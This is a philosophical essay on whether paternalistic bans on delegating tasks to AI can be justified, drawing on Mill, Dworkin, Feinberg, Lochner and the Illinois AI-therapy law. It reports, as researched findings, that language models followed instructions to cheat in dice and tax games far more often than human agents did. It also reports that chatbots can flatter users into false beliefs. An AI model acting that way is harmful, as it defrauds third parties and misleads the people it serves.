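Someone can value liberty highly and still accept some paternalism. Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. A passer-by may seize him, because he wants to cross the river and doesn't want to fall into it. A soft paternalist accepts only this kind of interference. On this view, paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary (Arneson 1998, *Paternalism*). The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with the term "soft paternalism", added that others must respect a voluntary choice made with knowledge of the facts. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold the man back even if he knew the bridge was unsafe.

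If the retired woman has not noticed that "handle my appointments" covers cancelling chemotherapy, a soft paternalist could require the software company to point this out and wait for her answer. If she says that she understands and wants the AI to do it anyway, the soft paternalist has no further reason to interfere. A ban would still bind her, so a soft paternalist could defend it only if nobody's agreement to delegate were ever really voluntary, which is implausible for tasks like ordering groceries.

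Dworkin also separates weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, such as driving without a seat belt when she prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist will also overrule her ends. A weak paternalist has little reason to interfere with a loyal AI, because the AI aims for low risk if its user wants low risk. Someone who would ban the arrangement for the user's own good usually has to say that her wish to stop thinking about money is itself a mistake.

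One version of that claim concerns character more than welfare. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that people who outsource high-stakes decisions degrade their own dignity, even if the AI always decides correctly, because they lose the agency that comes from taking responsibility. A law based on this argument would be moral paternalism, which protects a person's character or moral well-being. But Susienka writes about judges, doctors and citizens, who owe something to the people their decisions affect, and her remedy is a right to a human decision in some of those cases. The retired woman's case is different because she doesn't owe it to anyone to choose her bond fund herself.

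### Making people choose

People who want others to make their own decisions often think they oppose paternalism, because they don't tell a woman which fund to buy and only insist that she pick it herself.

Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, replies that the line between active choosing and paternalism is often illusory. People have limited attention and know that they lack information and have biases, so many would rather let an institution they trust choose their health or retirement plan, and some would pay for the service. An institution that overrides this preference and insists that they choose may be practicing what he calls "choice-requiring paternalism". He considers this libertarian paternalism, which steers people without removing options, if they can opt out of choosing and accept a default, and non-libertarian paternalism if they must choose.

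The liberty objection works against a law that requires the retired woman to approve each trade, on the grounds that people ought to stay in charge of their own finances. Such a law meets all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism: it takes away an option she wants, she has not consented to it, and its rationale is that choosing is good for her. Her complaint is stronger than that of Sunstein's delegators because her AI is loyal, whereas they had to trust an employer or a government with interests of its own.

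Requiring someone to choose is not always paternalistic. A bank that asks a customer which of three accounts she wants, because it doesn't know, isn't trying to improve her. Nor is a legislature that requires people to sign their own wills so that relatives cannot forge them. Sunstein does not treat paternalism as automatically wrong. He judges it largely by how burdensome deciding is and how much harm errors do, so he could support forced choosing where delegates made frequent and serious mistakes, while Mill could not support it for that reason.

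### Protecting the ability to choose later

Supporters of a ban can argue that it serves the liberty the objection claims to defend, which is a better answer than that choosing is good for people. If long reliance on AI erodes judgment, as Cosmos Institute fears, then having to give tedious approvals at seventy may keep the retired woman able to manage her own savings at eighty.

Such a ban is still paternalistic, because it restrains the same woman it protects. Dworkin's third condition covers her interests and values as well as her welfare, and his encyclopedia entry lists protecting long-run autonomy as a possible justification for paternalism, using the example of a ban on drugs that destroy the mind. Mill gives a similar reason for not letting people sell themselves into slavery.

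The harm principle would protect almost no choices if a person's future self counted as someone else, because even eating pudding or staying up late would then harm another person. This is a problem for a supporter who might deny that the ban is paternalistic on the ground that the woman of seventy is harming a different person, the woman of eighty. Economists come close to this view when they speak of the harm people do to their future selves.

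It is better to admit the paternalism and argue that it is justified. It is relatively respectful, because it doesn't set the legislator's tastes above hers. If she wants to remain capable, it is weak paternalism, since it would stop her from defeating her own goal. But the argument works only if her ability fades, she will need it, and she can't recover it with a little practice. The approvals must also preserve that ability. This is the weakest part of the argument, since approving trades unread gives her no practice. A law with a serious chance of maintaining her judgment would make her choose the funds unaided, which is a much heavier burden.

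How much such facts can matter depends on which of Mill's arguments one accepts. Dworkin finds two in *On Liberty*. The first is utilitarian and holds that compelling people for their own good usually does more harm than good, which evidence could disprove in a particular case. The second holds that coercing an adult for her own good denies her standing as an independent person, and no evidence about skills or savings could refute that. Dworkin also quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who complained that Mill gave everyone "too much of the psychology of a middle-aged man" with settled desires. The retired woman fits that description fairly well, but it is a poor fit for a nineteen-year-old who hands all money management to an AI before learning how to do it.

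### Evidence of harm to the person who delegates

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups, examines how chatbots might disempower their users. The researchers used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three dangers: that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, that she was handing over her moral judgments, and that she was handing over actions that ought to express her values. They call these forms of "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom reveals what the user values or what she did next.

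Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

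The team also searched for signs that the danger had become real. For actions, it found such signs in 0.018% of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million. Typically, someone had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI drafted, then came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, since people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot. But the study has no comparison with messages that people wrote alone or with a friend's help, which people also regret.

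In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations that worried the researchers, those with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that a user had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where there were signs that she had acted against her own values.

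Whether a user notices a problem matters for the choice between soft and hard paternalism. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory because a chatbot confirmed it does not know that anything has gone wrong, so her satisfaction is poor evidence of informed consent. A soft paternalist could reasonably require the product to challenge her, and an AI that flatters its owner into error is hardly loyal in the relevant sense. Someone who regrets a message has noticed the problem herself, so she may need a pause before sending the next one, but she hardly needs a law that stops her from delegating.

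None of this applies to the retired woman's groceries. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deferring to an AI nor losing a skill is necessarily disempowering. On their definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered.

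There is evidence of skill loss in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and the doctors were performing many more examinations by then, so tiredness may explain some of the fall.

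Even if AI use explains the whole decline in the doctors' skill in the Polish study, the people harmed were patients. A rule that made doctors practise without AI would protect those patients, so it would not be paternalistic. The finding is much less relevant to a woman whose fading skill affects only her own savings. She most needs to be able to tell when the AI has stopped serving her and to stop using it, and neither the Polish study nor the experiment with high-school students and ChatGPT measured that ability.

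### Evidence of harm to other people

A ban has firmer support under premise 5 if delegating makes people more likely to wrong others. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The delegators gave the machine its instructions in different ways.

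| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues favour the explanation that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without telling it or spelling it out. The pattern was almost the same in a first study, where 597 participants had no choice about delegating, and in a second, where 801 could choose and about half delegated. So the pattern can't arise only because dishonest people are keener to delegate.

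Some of the drop to the lowest figure may come from the dial's design. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time.

In later experiments, participants gave written instructions to language models or human agents. In a version about tax, participants earned money and then declared it, with 35% of declared income going to the Red Cross. People who instructed a machine intended it to declare 82.9% of their income, against 85.0% for those who instructed a human. This gap was small, but the agents differed much more in how they responded to instructions to cheat fully. Across the dice and tax games, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of these instructions, and the models roughly 60% to 95%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

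Assuming the AI is loyal doesn't help here and may make matters worse. An AI that does whatever its owner asks will hide income that a human bookkeeper might refuse to hide. If the retired woman also lets her AI handle her tax return and tells it to "keep the bill as low as you can", other taxpayers have a legitimate interest in what it does.

That interest could justify making her answerable for a false return whoever prepared it, or requiring tax software to ask for explicit instructions rather than a general goal. It could perhaps justify making her confirm the final figures, though the experiments support this only indirectly, because nobody tested whether people become honest again when they have to approve a machine's report. The wrong is the cheating, which is already illegal, not the delegation, and a ban on delegating menus would prevent no fraud. Mill accepted that the state may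 act to prevent crimes as well as punish them, but warned that it could abuse the power to prevent far more easily than the power to punish, since almost any freedom makes some offence easier.

### The Illinois law on AI therapy

Illinois requires human involvement in therapy, though the people this requirement protects may not want it. The state's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. Under section 20, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can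 carry a fine of up to $10,000.

The penalties apply to providers. A client who confides in a chatbot commits no offence, and someone who runs a model on her own computer for her own use isn't offering anything to the public. The act also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy.

But a client cannot waive the main rule. A therapist needs her written consent only to use AI to help with the records of a session that is recorded or transcribed. The AI may not draw up her treatment plan without review, even if she and her therapist both want it to. A defender of the rule could say that clients can judge a loss of privacy but not the quality of a treatment plan. That may well be true, but it is a paternalistic reason for the rule.

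In Dworkin's terms the paternalism is impure, because the law restrains one group to protect another. His examples include professional licensing and a ban on making cigarettes. He distinguishes such laws from pollution laws, which prevent harm to others, because a smoker can avoid the harm by not smoking, while the neighbour of a polluting factory has no such option. He suggests that impure paternalism may need stronger reasons than the pure kind, since the people it restrains don't get the benefit.

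Mill's argument for regulating trade does not seem to justify the law. In *On Liberty* he called trade "a social act" because whoever sells to the public affects other people's interests, and so comes within society's jurisdiction. A state may therefore punish fraud and require safe working conditions. But he made an exception for laws meant to make a product hard or impossible to get, such as the prohibition of alcohol in Maine. He held that these laws interfere with the buyer's liberty, even though they restrain only the seller.

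So a ban's effect on an informed client matters more than who is fined for breaking it. Mill could accept a rule against passing off a chatbot as a qualified therapist, because it prevents deception. But stopping an adult from buying honestly labelled AI therapy is the kind of restriction he put in the exception. This burdens her less than a ban on users would, because she can still talk to a general chatbot, but the reason for restricting her is the same.

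The legislature had other reasons. The act's stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers. The National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes a statement that adds protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health workers. Concern for children was another reason. Mill's principle covers only adults, so a ban for children would be easy to defend, but it could be limited to them. Protecting therapists' jobs isn't paternalistic, though on Mill's view therapists are not wronged when they lose customers to a cheaper rival. Some clients are in such distress that their choices are barely voluntary, and a soft paternalist could protect them. The remaining case for stopping a calm, well-informed adult from using AI therapy is hard paternalism.

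Many people will accept that result, because they already accept licences for human therapists. Mill opposed licensing because he thought it too dangerous to let governments exclude people from professions for lack of qualifications. He preferred public certificates that customers could take into account or ignore. Anyone who supports licensing has already rejected premise 5, and so cannot use it against the Illinois law alone. They can still object that the act gives an AI system no way to qualify, however good it becomes, while a human therapist can qualify by training and passing examinations.

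## Delegation that cannot be taken back

Mill opposed professional licensing and the prohibition of alcohol, but in the last chapter of *On Liberty* he argued that a person may not sell himself into slavery, even if the sale harms nobody else. Some critics of AI have taken up this example, including the ethicist Brian Patrick Green. In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025), Green warns that people who leave every task to AI would become "effectively enslaved" to it, and says we owe it to anyone selling herself into slavery to stop her. If the comparison holds, Mill's own principle would support a ban on delegation, and the liberty objection would lose its main authority.

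### Mill's argument

The example comes from Mill's discussion of agreements that affect only the people who make them. He thought people should generally keep such agreements, but he noted that courts sometimes release a person from one that harms him. In England and most other "civilised countries", a contract to sell oneself into slavery was void.

Mill's reason for leaving voluntary choices alone was that a man's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable, and that he will usually do best if others let him pursue his good in his own way. But when he sells himself into slavery, he makes one free choice that rules out all later ones, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. His staying with his master is then no evidence that the life suits him, because he cannot leave. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom does not require anyone to be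 "free not to be free".

This combines an argument about self-defeat with an argument about evidence. According to the self-defeat argument, we respect people's choices in order to protect their continuing power to choose, so we have no reason to respect a choice that destroys this power. The evidence argument makes the more modest claim that outsiders can presume an arrangement is good for someone while she is free to leave it, but have no basis for presuming this once she isn't. The evidence argument is more useful for AI because leaving can be difficult to any degree.

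Mill thought these reasons had "far wider application" than slavery, although life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. He doubted that any agreement should be impossible to withdraw from, except contracts about money or money's worth. He cited the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that contracts for personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. Mill added that people have moral obligations to those they have encouraged to plan around a promise, though these obligations should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave. An AI presumably hasn't made life plans that depend on managing the retired woman's savings, so she doesn't have even this moral reason to continue the arrangement.

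In Mill's example, the court refuses to enforce the contract but punishes nobody. Mill sometimes wanted the law to go further. Pérez Salazar (2021), in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, quotes an 1871 letter in which Mill proposed making it a criminal offence to enter into contracts that bound Chinese migrants to particular employers in America. Mill called these contracts a form of slavery even though they ran for a fixed term.

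### Was Mill consistent?

Stopping a man, for his own good, from selling himself into slavery looks like the paternalism that Mill rejected. Gerald Dworkin thought it was, and drew from it the general principle that paternalism is justified only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. Sneddon (2001) points out in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* that Dworkin applied this principle to seat belts, motorcycle helmets and fluoride in drinking water. The principle could equally justify stopping the retired woman from delegating anything she might later forget how to do, so anyone who accepts it has given up most of the liberty objection.

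The philosopher C. L. Ten, whose view Pérez Salazar summarises, read Mill more narrowly. On this reading, the slave contract is special because it is irrevocable and removes every future choice about the slave's status. If the slave could leave at set intervals, the contract would resemble many ordinary contracts that limit freedom. A man could even serve another voluntarily until he died, as long as no court would hold him to it. Mill's letter about Chinese migrants fits badly with this reading, but the principle that people may make mistakes as long as they keep the chance to correct them is attractive in its own right.

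David Archard's *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990) also defends Mill's consistency. Archard argues that refusing to recognise a slave contract follows from the reasons for the liberty principle, so it is not a paternalistic exception to that principle. This defence works best if the contract extinguishes freedom. It gives little support for banning an arrangement that only reduces freedom.

Richard Arneson thinks critics of Mill's general rule confuse freedom with autonomy. In *Mill versus paternalism* (1980), he defines freedom as the opportunity to act on one's desires, and autonomy as the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and take responsibility for the results. A law against selling oneself into slavery gives a man more freedom later by overriding his autonomy now. If the liberty principle protects autonomy rather than freedom, Mill should have allowed the sale.

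Joel Feinberg's theory leads to a similar result. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty includes the power to give up some or all of one's later freedom. The present self has authority over the future self, just as a young man can run up debts he will regret at fifty. But Feinberg requires the choice to be more fully voluntary when the harm is greater or harder to reverse. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he imagines a man about to chop off his own hand. A policeman may stop him, because hardly anyone would freely choose this. A tribunal should then establish whether he is calm, competent and free, and let him go ahead if he is.

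A woman who wanted to hand her savings to an AI permanently could ask for the same kind of hearing. But in *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg suggested that the state could reject all slave contracts by presuming that none is voluntary, since it cannot reliably identify the rare exceptions and mistakes would be terrible. A legislature could apply the same presumption to lifelong AI contracts, but not to everyday delegation such as help with shopping.

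Sneddon rejects the terms of this debate because he thinks freedom is valuable only as a means to autonomy. He distinguishes "shallow" autonomy, which concerns particular choices, from "deep" autonomy, which is a person's rule over her own life, and he would limit the shallow kind where the two conflict. On this view, it would be objectionable for the woman to permanently hand over every important decision, even if she wanted to. But she could hand over the choice of dinner, which is very shallow, without endangering her deep autonomy.

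The philosopher Robert Nozick took the opposite position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He considered whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery and wrote, "I believe that it would." He later accepted that some rights should be inalienable, according to a report cited by the economist and philosopher David Ellerman, but never developed a theory of them.

If the younger Nozick was right, the liberty objection would also protect irrevocable delegation. But suppose the retired woman signs for life and changes her mind after a year. The AI company would have to ask a court to stop her from managing her own money, and the state would have to enforce the order. The liberty objection is an odd basis for demanding such force. Nozick could reply that courts also enforce debts against people who have changed their minds, but a debtor owes someone money, whereas the company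 wants control over the rest of her financial life.

### Ellerman's argument from responsibility

Ellerman (2024), in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, thinks that arguments about consent miss the main problem, which is that a person cannot in fact hand over responsible agency, meaning the capacity to decide and to answer for his decisions. A slave who obeys an order is still deciding to obey it. A contract that makes him legally a thing therefore depends on a transfer that cannot happen, so it is void even if he sincerely agreed to it.

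Ellerman illustrates this with a hired burglar. If people could make themselves into their employers' tools, the burglar would be innocent and only his employer would be guilty, but courts convict both. American slave law contained the same contradiction, since judges treated a slave as a thing in civil matters and as a person when he committed a crime. Ellerman also applies the argument to coverture, the old form of marriage in which a wife lost her separate legal identity, although marrying did not make her any less competent.

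This argument doesn't depend on what is good for the slave, so it avoids the charge of paternalism. But it may also rule out ordinary employment, since an employee too decides for herself whether to follow instructions. Ellerman accepts this implication and has written a book calling for the abolition of the ordinary employment contract in favour of workplace democracy. Most people who would void a slave contract would not void an employment contract, so they need a further reason to treat the two differently. The obvious candidate is that a slave contract is irrevocable.

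Delegation to AI differs from both cases because the AI actually makes the decisions. When it moves the retired woman's savings into a bond fund, she isn't obeying it and may even be asleep. But she cannot transfer her responsibility for putting it in charge. Ellerman's argument therefore gives courts a good reason to reject "my AI did it" as a defence. If the furniture firm's AI turns down every applicant over fifty, the owners should answer for it. And if the woman is able to manage her money, courts should not let a contract she signed make her legally unable to.

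Ellerman's argument does not count against an arrangement that a person can end. He distinguishes alienating a right from delegating it revocably, and uses this distinction to separate a people who surrender to a ruler from a people who elect a government.

Ellerman also considers a science-fiction case in which someone else controls a person through a computer in her brain. She would then really lose her agency for a while, so a contract saying so would be accurate. He describes her as "robbed" of her personhood. To argue that the contract is void, he would need to explain why the loss is bad, which would bring him closer to Mill.

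### How far the comparison with AI holds

Delegating to a loyal AI differs from slavery because the AI serves its user's purposes rather than a master's. The retired woman has handed over her savings, groceries and appointments, but unlike a slave, who gives up every part of his life, she still chooses her friends, her religion and where she lives. She can also normally tell the AI to stop.

Green answers that masters can be enslaved too. He borrows the idea from a reading of the German philosopher Hegel, on which a master who relies on his slave for everything is in a sense the slave's captive. People who use AI for everything would choose their goals but could not reach them on their own. This is a weakness, but it isn't slavery unless someone can exploit it. A loyal AI would not threaten to stop buying a user's food, but the company that runs it could triple the price, and the more she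 depends on the AI, the more she would have to pay.

Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, worries about dependence even where nobody exploits it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes an "irrevocable decline" of human autonomy under an AI that acts in everyone's interests. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who cannot. People would have to choose between deciding for themselves, with worse results, and submitting to the AI.

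But a person who could leave and prefers to stay isn't under a conservatorship, because someone under a conservatorship cannot dismiss her guardian unless a court agrees. If managing her own savings would cost the retired woman 2% a year, she has an expensive alternative, and her decision to stay is some evidence that the AI suits her. Krook's scenario comes closer to Mill's when he adds that institutions would start to resist human decisions. If the woman's bank stopped accepting instructions from humans, she could no longer go back to managing her savings herself.

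### When she can leave only on paper

The right to dismiss an AI is worth little to someone who cannot manage without it. The evidence argument suggests a way to judge how serious this is. Let $B$ be what the retired woman would gain over the coming years by taking her savings back, ignoring the trouble of doing so, and let $C$ be the cost of that trouble. If she judges both correctly and cares only about the result, her staying shows only that

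$$B \le C.$$

Suppose leaving would cost her £600, counting an evening class and the clumsy mistakes she would make. If she stays, that shows the AI is serving her at most £600 worse than she would serve herself. If leaving would cost £60,000, the AI could be doing a very bad job and she would still stay. Mill's slave cannot leave at all, so his staying is no evidence of how well the arrangement serves him.

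Delegation that is hard to reverse in practice can therefore be more or less like Mill's case. It comes close when leaving is so hard that the person delegating would put up with almost any treatment, and when the arrangement covers so much of her life that she has few other choices. Delegating the grocery shopping is nowhere near this, since she can walk to a shop. The nineteen-year-old who never learned to manage money may come closer, particularly if the same AI later also chooses the job and the flat.

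Why it is hard to stop delegating also matters. Lost skills are the most familiar reason, but a person can often relearn them or hire somebody else. Green distinguishes this deskilling from dependency, where an AI does something that no human could do. Someone who can live alone only because an AI runs her household is dependent in a broader sense, and giving it up might mean moving into a care home. Many disabled people depend on wheelchairs in much the same way, and nobody would forbid them to have wheelchairs because they could not easily give them up.

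Human alternatives can also disappear. If every financial adviser in her town retires because the customers have moved to AI, the woman cannot go back to one. She lost this option because of what everybody did, not because she signed it away, and she could not have kept it open by refusing to delegate. Her loss belongs with worries about a society-wide loss of control more than with self-enslavement.

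Mill's remedy also works poorly here, because a court can refuse to enforce a contract for life but cannot restore a skill she has forgotten. A ban would keep her from getting stuck only by preventing her from delegating at all, which is drastic if the law could instead make it easier to leave, for example through rules on renewal and exit.

### What people may not delegate to each other

Lawyers dealt with these problems long before AI. Under the standard American definition, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and "subject to the principal's control". Kolt (2026) applies this definition to AI in *Governing AI Agents* and warns that monitoring may not work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly. A user could therefore keep legal control of an agent after losing much of that control in practice.

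Under English and American common law, a principal can usually withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even if she promised not to. She may owe compensation for breaking her promise, but the agent can no longer act for her. The main exception protects an agent or third party with a stake of its own. For example, a borrower who authorises a lender to sell his shares if he doesn't repay cannot cancel that authority before the sale. An AI has no such stake, though a company that lends its users money might. The law is close to Mill's position, including his exception for money.

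A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to act for her. An ordinary one traditionally lapses if she loses mental capacity, but a durable one continues. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides for a durable power called a lasting power of attorney. It must be registered with a public office and requires a certificate that she understands it and is under no undue pressure. Once she loses capacity she can no longer revoke it, but the Court of Protection can remove an attorney who abuses the role.

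So the law permits a delegation that the delegator can no longer withdraw, but only once she has lost the capacity to decide whether to withdraw it, and a court can then act for her. This addresses the best reason for wanting an irrevocable arrangement, which is the fear of what she might do when confused. The attorney must be a human adult or, for property and money, a trust corporation, so the retired woman could not appoint her AI.

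Some powers also have to be granted expressly. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that more than half of American states have adopted, general authority over someone's property doesn't include the power to make gifts from it or change who inherits under a trust. In England and Wales, an attorney may refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it. Under a similar rule for AI, "handle my appointments" would not cover cancelling chemotherapy unless the woman had expressly included it.

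There are also acts that people generally have to do in person:

| Act | Usual rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Making a will | In England and Wales, an attorney cannot make one | A helper may sign in the maker's presence and at her direction, and the Court of Protection can authorise a will for someone who lacks capacity |
| Marrying | In England and Wales, both partners must attend | Montana allows proxies for both if one partner lives there or is on active military service |
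| Voting in public elections | American voters cannot appoint a proxy | The UK, France and the Netherlands allow proxies, and American voters who cannot see or read the ballot can have help |

Many of these exceptions let someone else carry out a decision but not make it. A proxy in Montana says the vows but doesn't choose the husband. English law is less strict about wills than it first appears, since a person may let her trustees choose which members of a group she has named will receive the money.

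Irreversibility explains some of this. A will takes effect when its maker is dead and can no longer correct a delegate's mistake, and a marriage is hard to undo. Neither reason applies to buying a bag of potatoes. Voting needs a different explanation, because a voter who dislikes how her proxy voted can choose another proxy next time.

### The voter and her proxy

A British voter who cannot get to the polling station can appoint her brother as her proxy. She can tell him which candidate to vote for or leave it to him, and the secret ballot prevents officials from checking. She can cancel the appointment before the deadline, or still vote in person on election day if she arrives before he has voted. Her delegation is revocable until he votes, after which nobody can take back the ballot.

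She could not appoint her AI, because a proxy has to be eligible to vote. In Great Britain, one person can also act as proxy for at most four voters, of whom at most two may be living in the country as ordinary voters. This limit prevents anyone from collecting hundreds of votes, or the millions that one AI product might cast. Preventing that concentration of votes is a reason to bar AI proxies, but it concerns power over other citizens, not the voter enslaving herself.

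Mill's argument would apply if she signed a contract giving an AI company her vote for life. A court should refuse to enforce it, and Ellerman notes that contracts to sell votes are already void. A court should also refuse to enforce a clause that forbids the retired woman ever to take back her savings. Without these terms, both women could still start using AI and stop when they chose, so a legislator who wants to prevent them from starting needs an argument other than Mill's.

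## Freedom of contract for persons and for firms

A court that refuses to enforce a contract for life still leaves people free to make shorter ones. A ban on delegation would also override agreements that either side can end at any time, and this gives the liberty objection a second form. Suppose a furniture firm and a timber merchant agree that their AI systems will settle the price and quantity of every delivery between them. Both want the arrangement and understand it. A law requiring a human to approve each delivery would override their agreement even if the legislature thought both sets of owners competent. On this version of the objection, a law that insults no one is still wrong if it restricts freedom of contract, the liberty to make binding agreements on terms the parties choose.

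One explanation of why it is wrong to cancel or forbid a contract is that each party loses some liberty. The legal scholar Charles Fried gives a fuller explanation in *Contract as Promise* (1981), which bases contract on the duty to keep promises. On his view, an agreement gives each side a right against the other that neither had before. Cancelling an existing contract would then be worse than forbidding future ones, because it takes away a right that somebody already holds.

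On either explanation, the agreement must not wrong anyone outside it. If two furniture makers let their AI systems agree on the same high price for a table, their customers have a complaint even though both makers are willing.

Mill gives this form of the objection only limited support. He thought governments should generally leave trade alone because competition makes goods cheaper and better. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that these grounds for free trade are "different from, though equally solid with, the principle of individual liberty". Anyone who uses Mill to defend the timber agreement therefore has to argue about its results, and evidence could count against it.

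### *Lochner* and the bakers

American courts once treated freedom of contract as a constitutional right. An 1895 New York law limited bakery employees to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week, with no exception for employees who wanted to work more. Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner in Utica, paid a $50 fine for letting an employee work longer, and appealed.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lochner by five votes to four in *Lochner v. State of New York* (1905). The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away a person's liberty without due process of law, and Justice Rufus Peckham held for the majority that this liberty includes making contracts about one's work. Employer and employee both had this liberty, one to buy labour and the other to sell it. A state could still limit it under the police power, its general authority to protect health, safety and morals. Judges had to decide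 whether a law was a "fair, reasonable, and appropriate" use of that power or an arbitrary interference.

Peckham rejected two defences of the bakery law. He held that it could not be justified as a labour law, because bakers were as intelligent as other workers and could look after themselves. They were "in no sense wards of the State". He also rejected it as a health law, because shorter hours did not make bread cleaner and baking was not unhealthy enough to justify special treatment. If a slight risk to health were sufficient, he warned, legislatures could also limit the hours of bank clerks, locksmiths and cabinetmakers.

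Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for three of the dissenters, accepted that liberty of contract existed but put the burden of argument on those challenging the law. He cited medical writers who described lungs inflamed by flour dust and said that bakers seldom lived past fifty. He thought the legislature's view should prevail where the evidence left room for honest disagreement. He added that legislators may have believed bakers were accepting exhausting hours out of need.

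Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented alone and went further. In *Dissent in Lochner v. New York* (1905), he complained that the majority had relied on "an economic theory which a large part of the country does not entertain". He considered his own view of the theory irrelevant, because a majority of citizens may write its opinions into law, as it had done with Sunday closing and limits on interest. In his best-known line, he wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", a book that argued for a minimal state.

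The three judges would have applied quite different tests to a ban on delegating to AI. Peckham's test resembles the presumption of liberty enforced by judges, so a legislature would have to prove that AI pricing does real damage. Harlan would have upheld the ban if the damage were seriously arguable. Holmes would have upheld it unless every fair-minded person had to admit that it violated fundamental principles, a test that few laws fail.

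Peckham also suspected that the health argument concealed other motives, and the history gives this suspicion some support. According to a university's edition of *Lochner v. New York*, Henry Weismann, a leader of the bakers' union, fought for the law in the 1890s, then became a master baker and helped represent Lochner against it. A ban on delegation would attract similar suspicion if its main backers were people whose work the AI would replace.

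### *West Coast Hotel* and the law today

Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York* dates the "Lochner era" from 1897 to 1937. The Supreme Court often struck down economic regulations in those years, though it upheld many others. In 1923 it struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C.

The era ended with *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937). Elsie Parrish, a hotel chambermaid in Washington state, sued her employer for the difference between her pay and the state's minimum wage for women, $14.50 for a 48-hour week. The Supreme Court ruled for her, again by five votes to four, and overruled the 1923 decision. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution protects liberty but does not mention freedom of contract, and that a reasonable regulation in the community's interest satisfies due process. He pointed to the weak bargaining position of low-paid women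 and to the taxpayers who had to support them when their wages were too low to live on. Justice George Sutherland objected in dissent that women were the legal equals of men and had the same right to make their own bargains.

American judges have deferred to legislatures on economic matters ever since. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from putting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices admitted that the law might be needless and wasteful, but upheld it because the legislature could have had a reason for it, and they suggested some themselves. Under that standard, a law requiring a human to approve furniture prices would almost certainly survive a challenge based on freedom of contract alone.

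Existing contracts have slightly more protection. A separate clause of the Constitution forbids states from impairing the obligation of contracts, and since 1827 the Supreme Court has applied it only to agreements made before the law in question. If the furniture firm signed a three-year contract for a pricing AI in January and its state banned such pricing in June, the firm could sue, but it would probably lose if the ban were a reasonable way to achieve a significant public purpose. Fried's theory would lead us to expect this distinction between old and new contracts.

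Business plaintiffs now tend to look for other constitutional arguments, and judges still often accept a government's reasons. In July 2026, landlords lost an appeal against New York City's restrictions on brokers' fees. The judges found the city had shown that the fees made housing less affordable and moving harder, and that the law helped (Pullano 2026, *Landlords lose appeal challenging NYC broker fee ban*).

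*Lochner* has become something of an insult. *Freedom of Contract and the “Political Economy” of Lochner v. New York* quotes a Supreme Court majority that, accused of repeating the decision's mistake, replies that the dissenting justice is the one repeating it.

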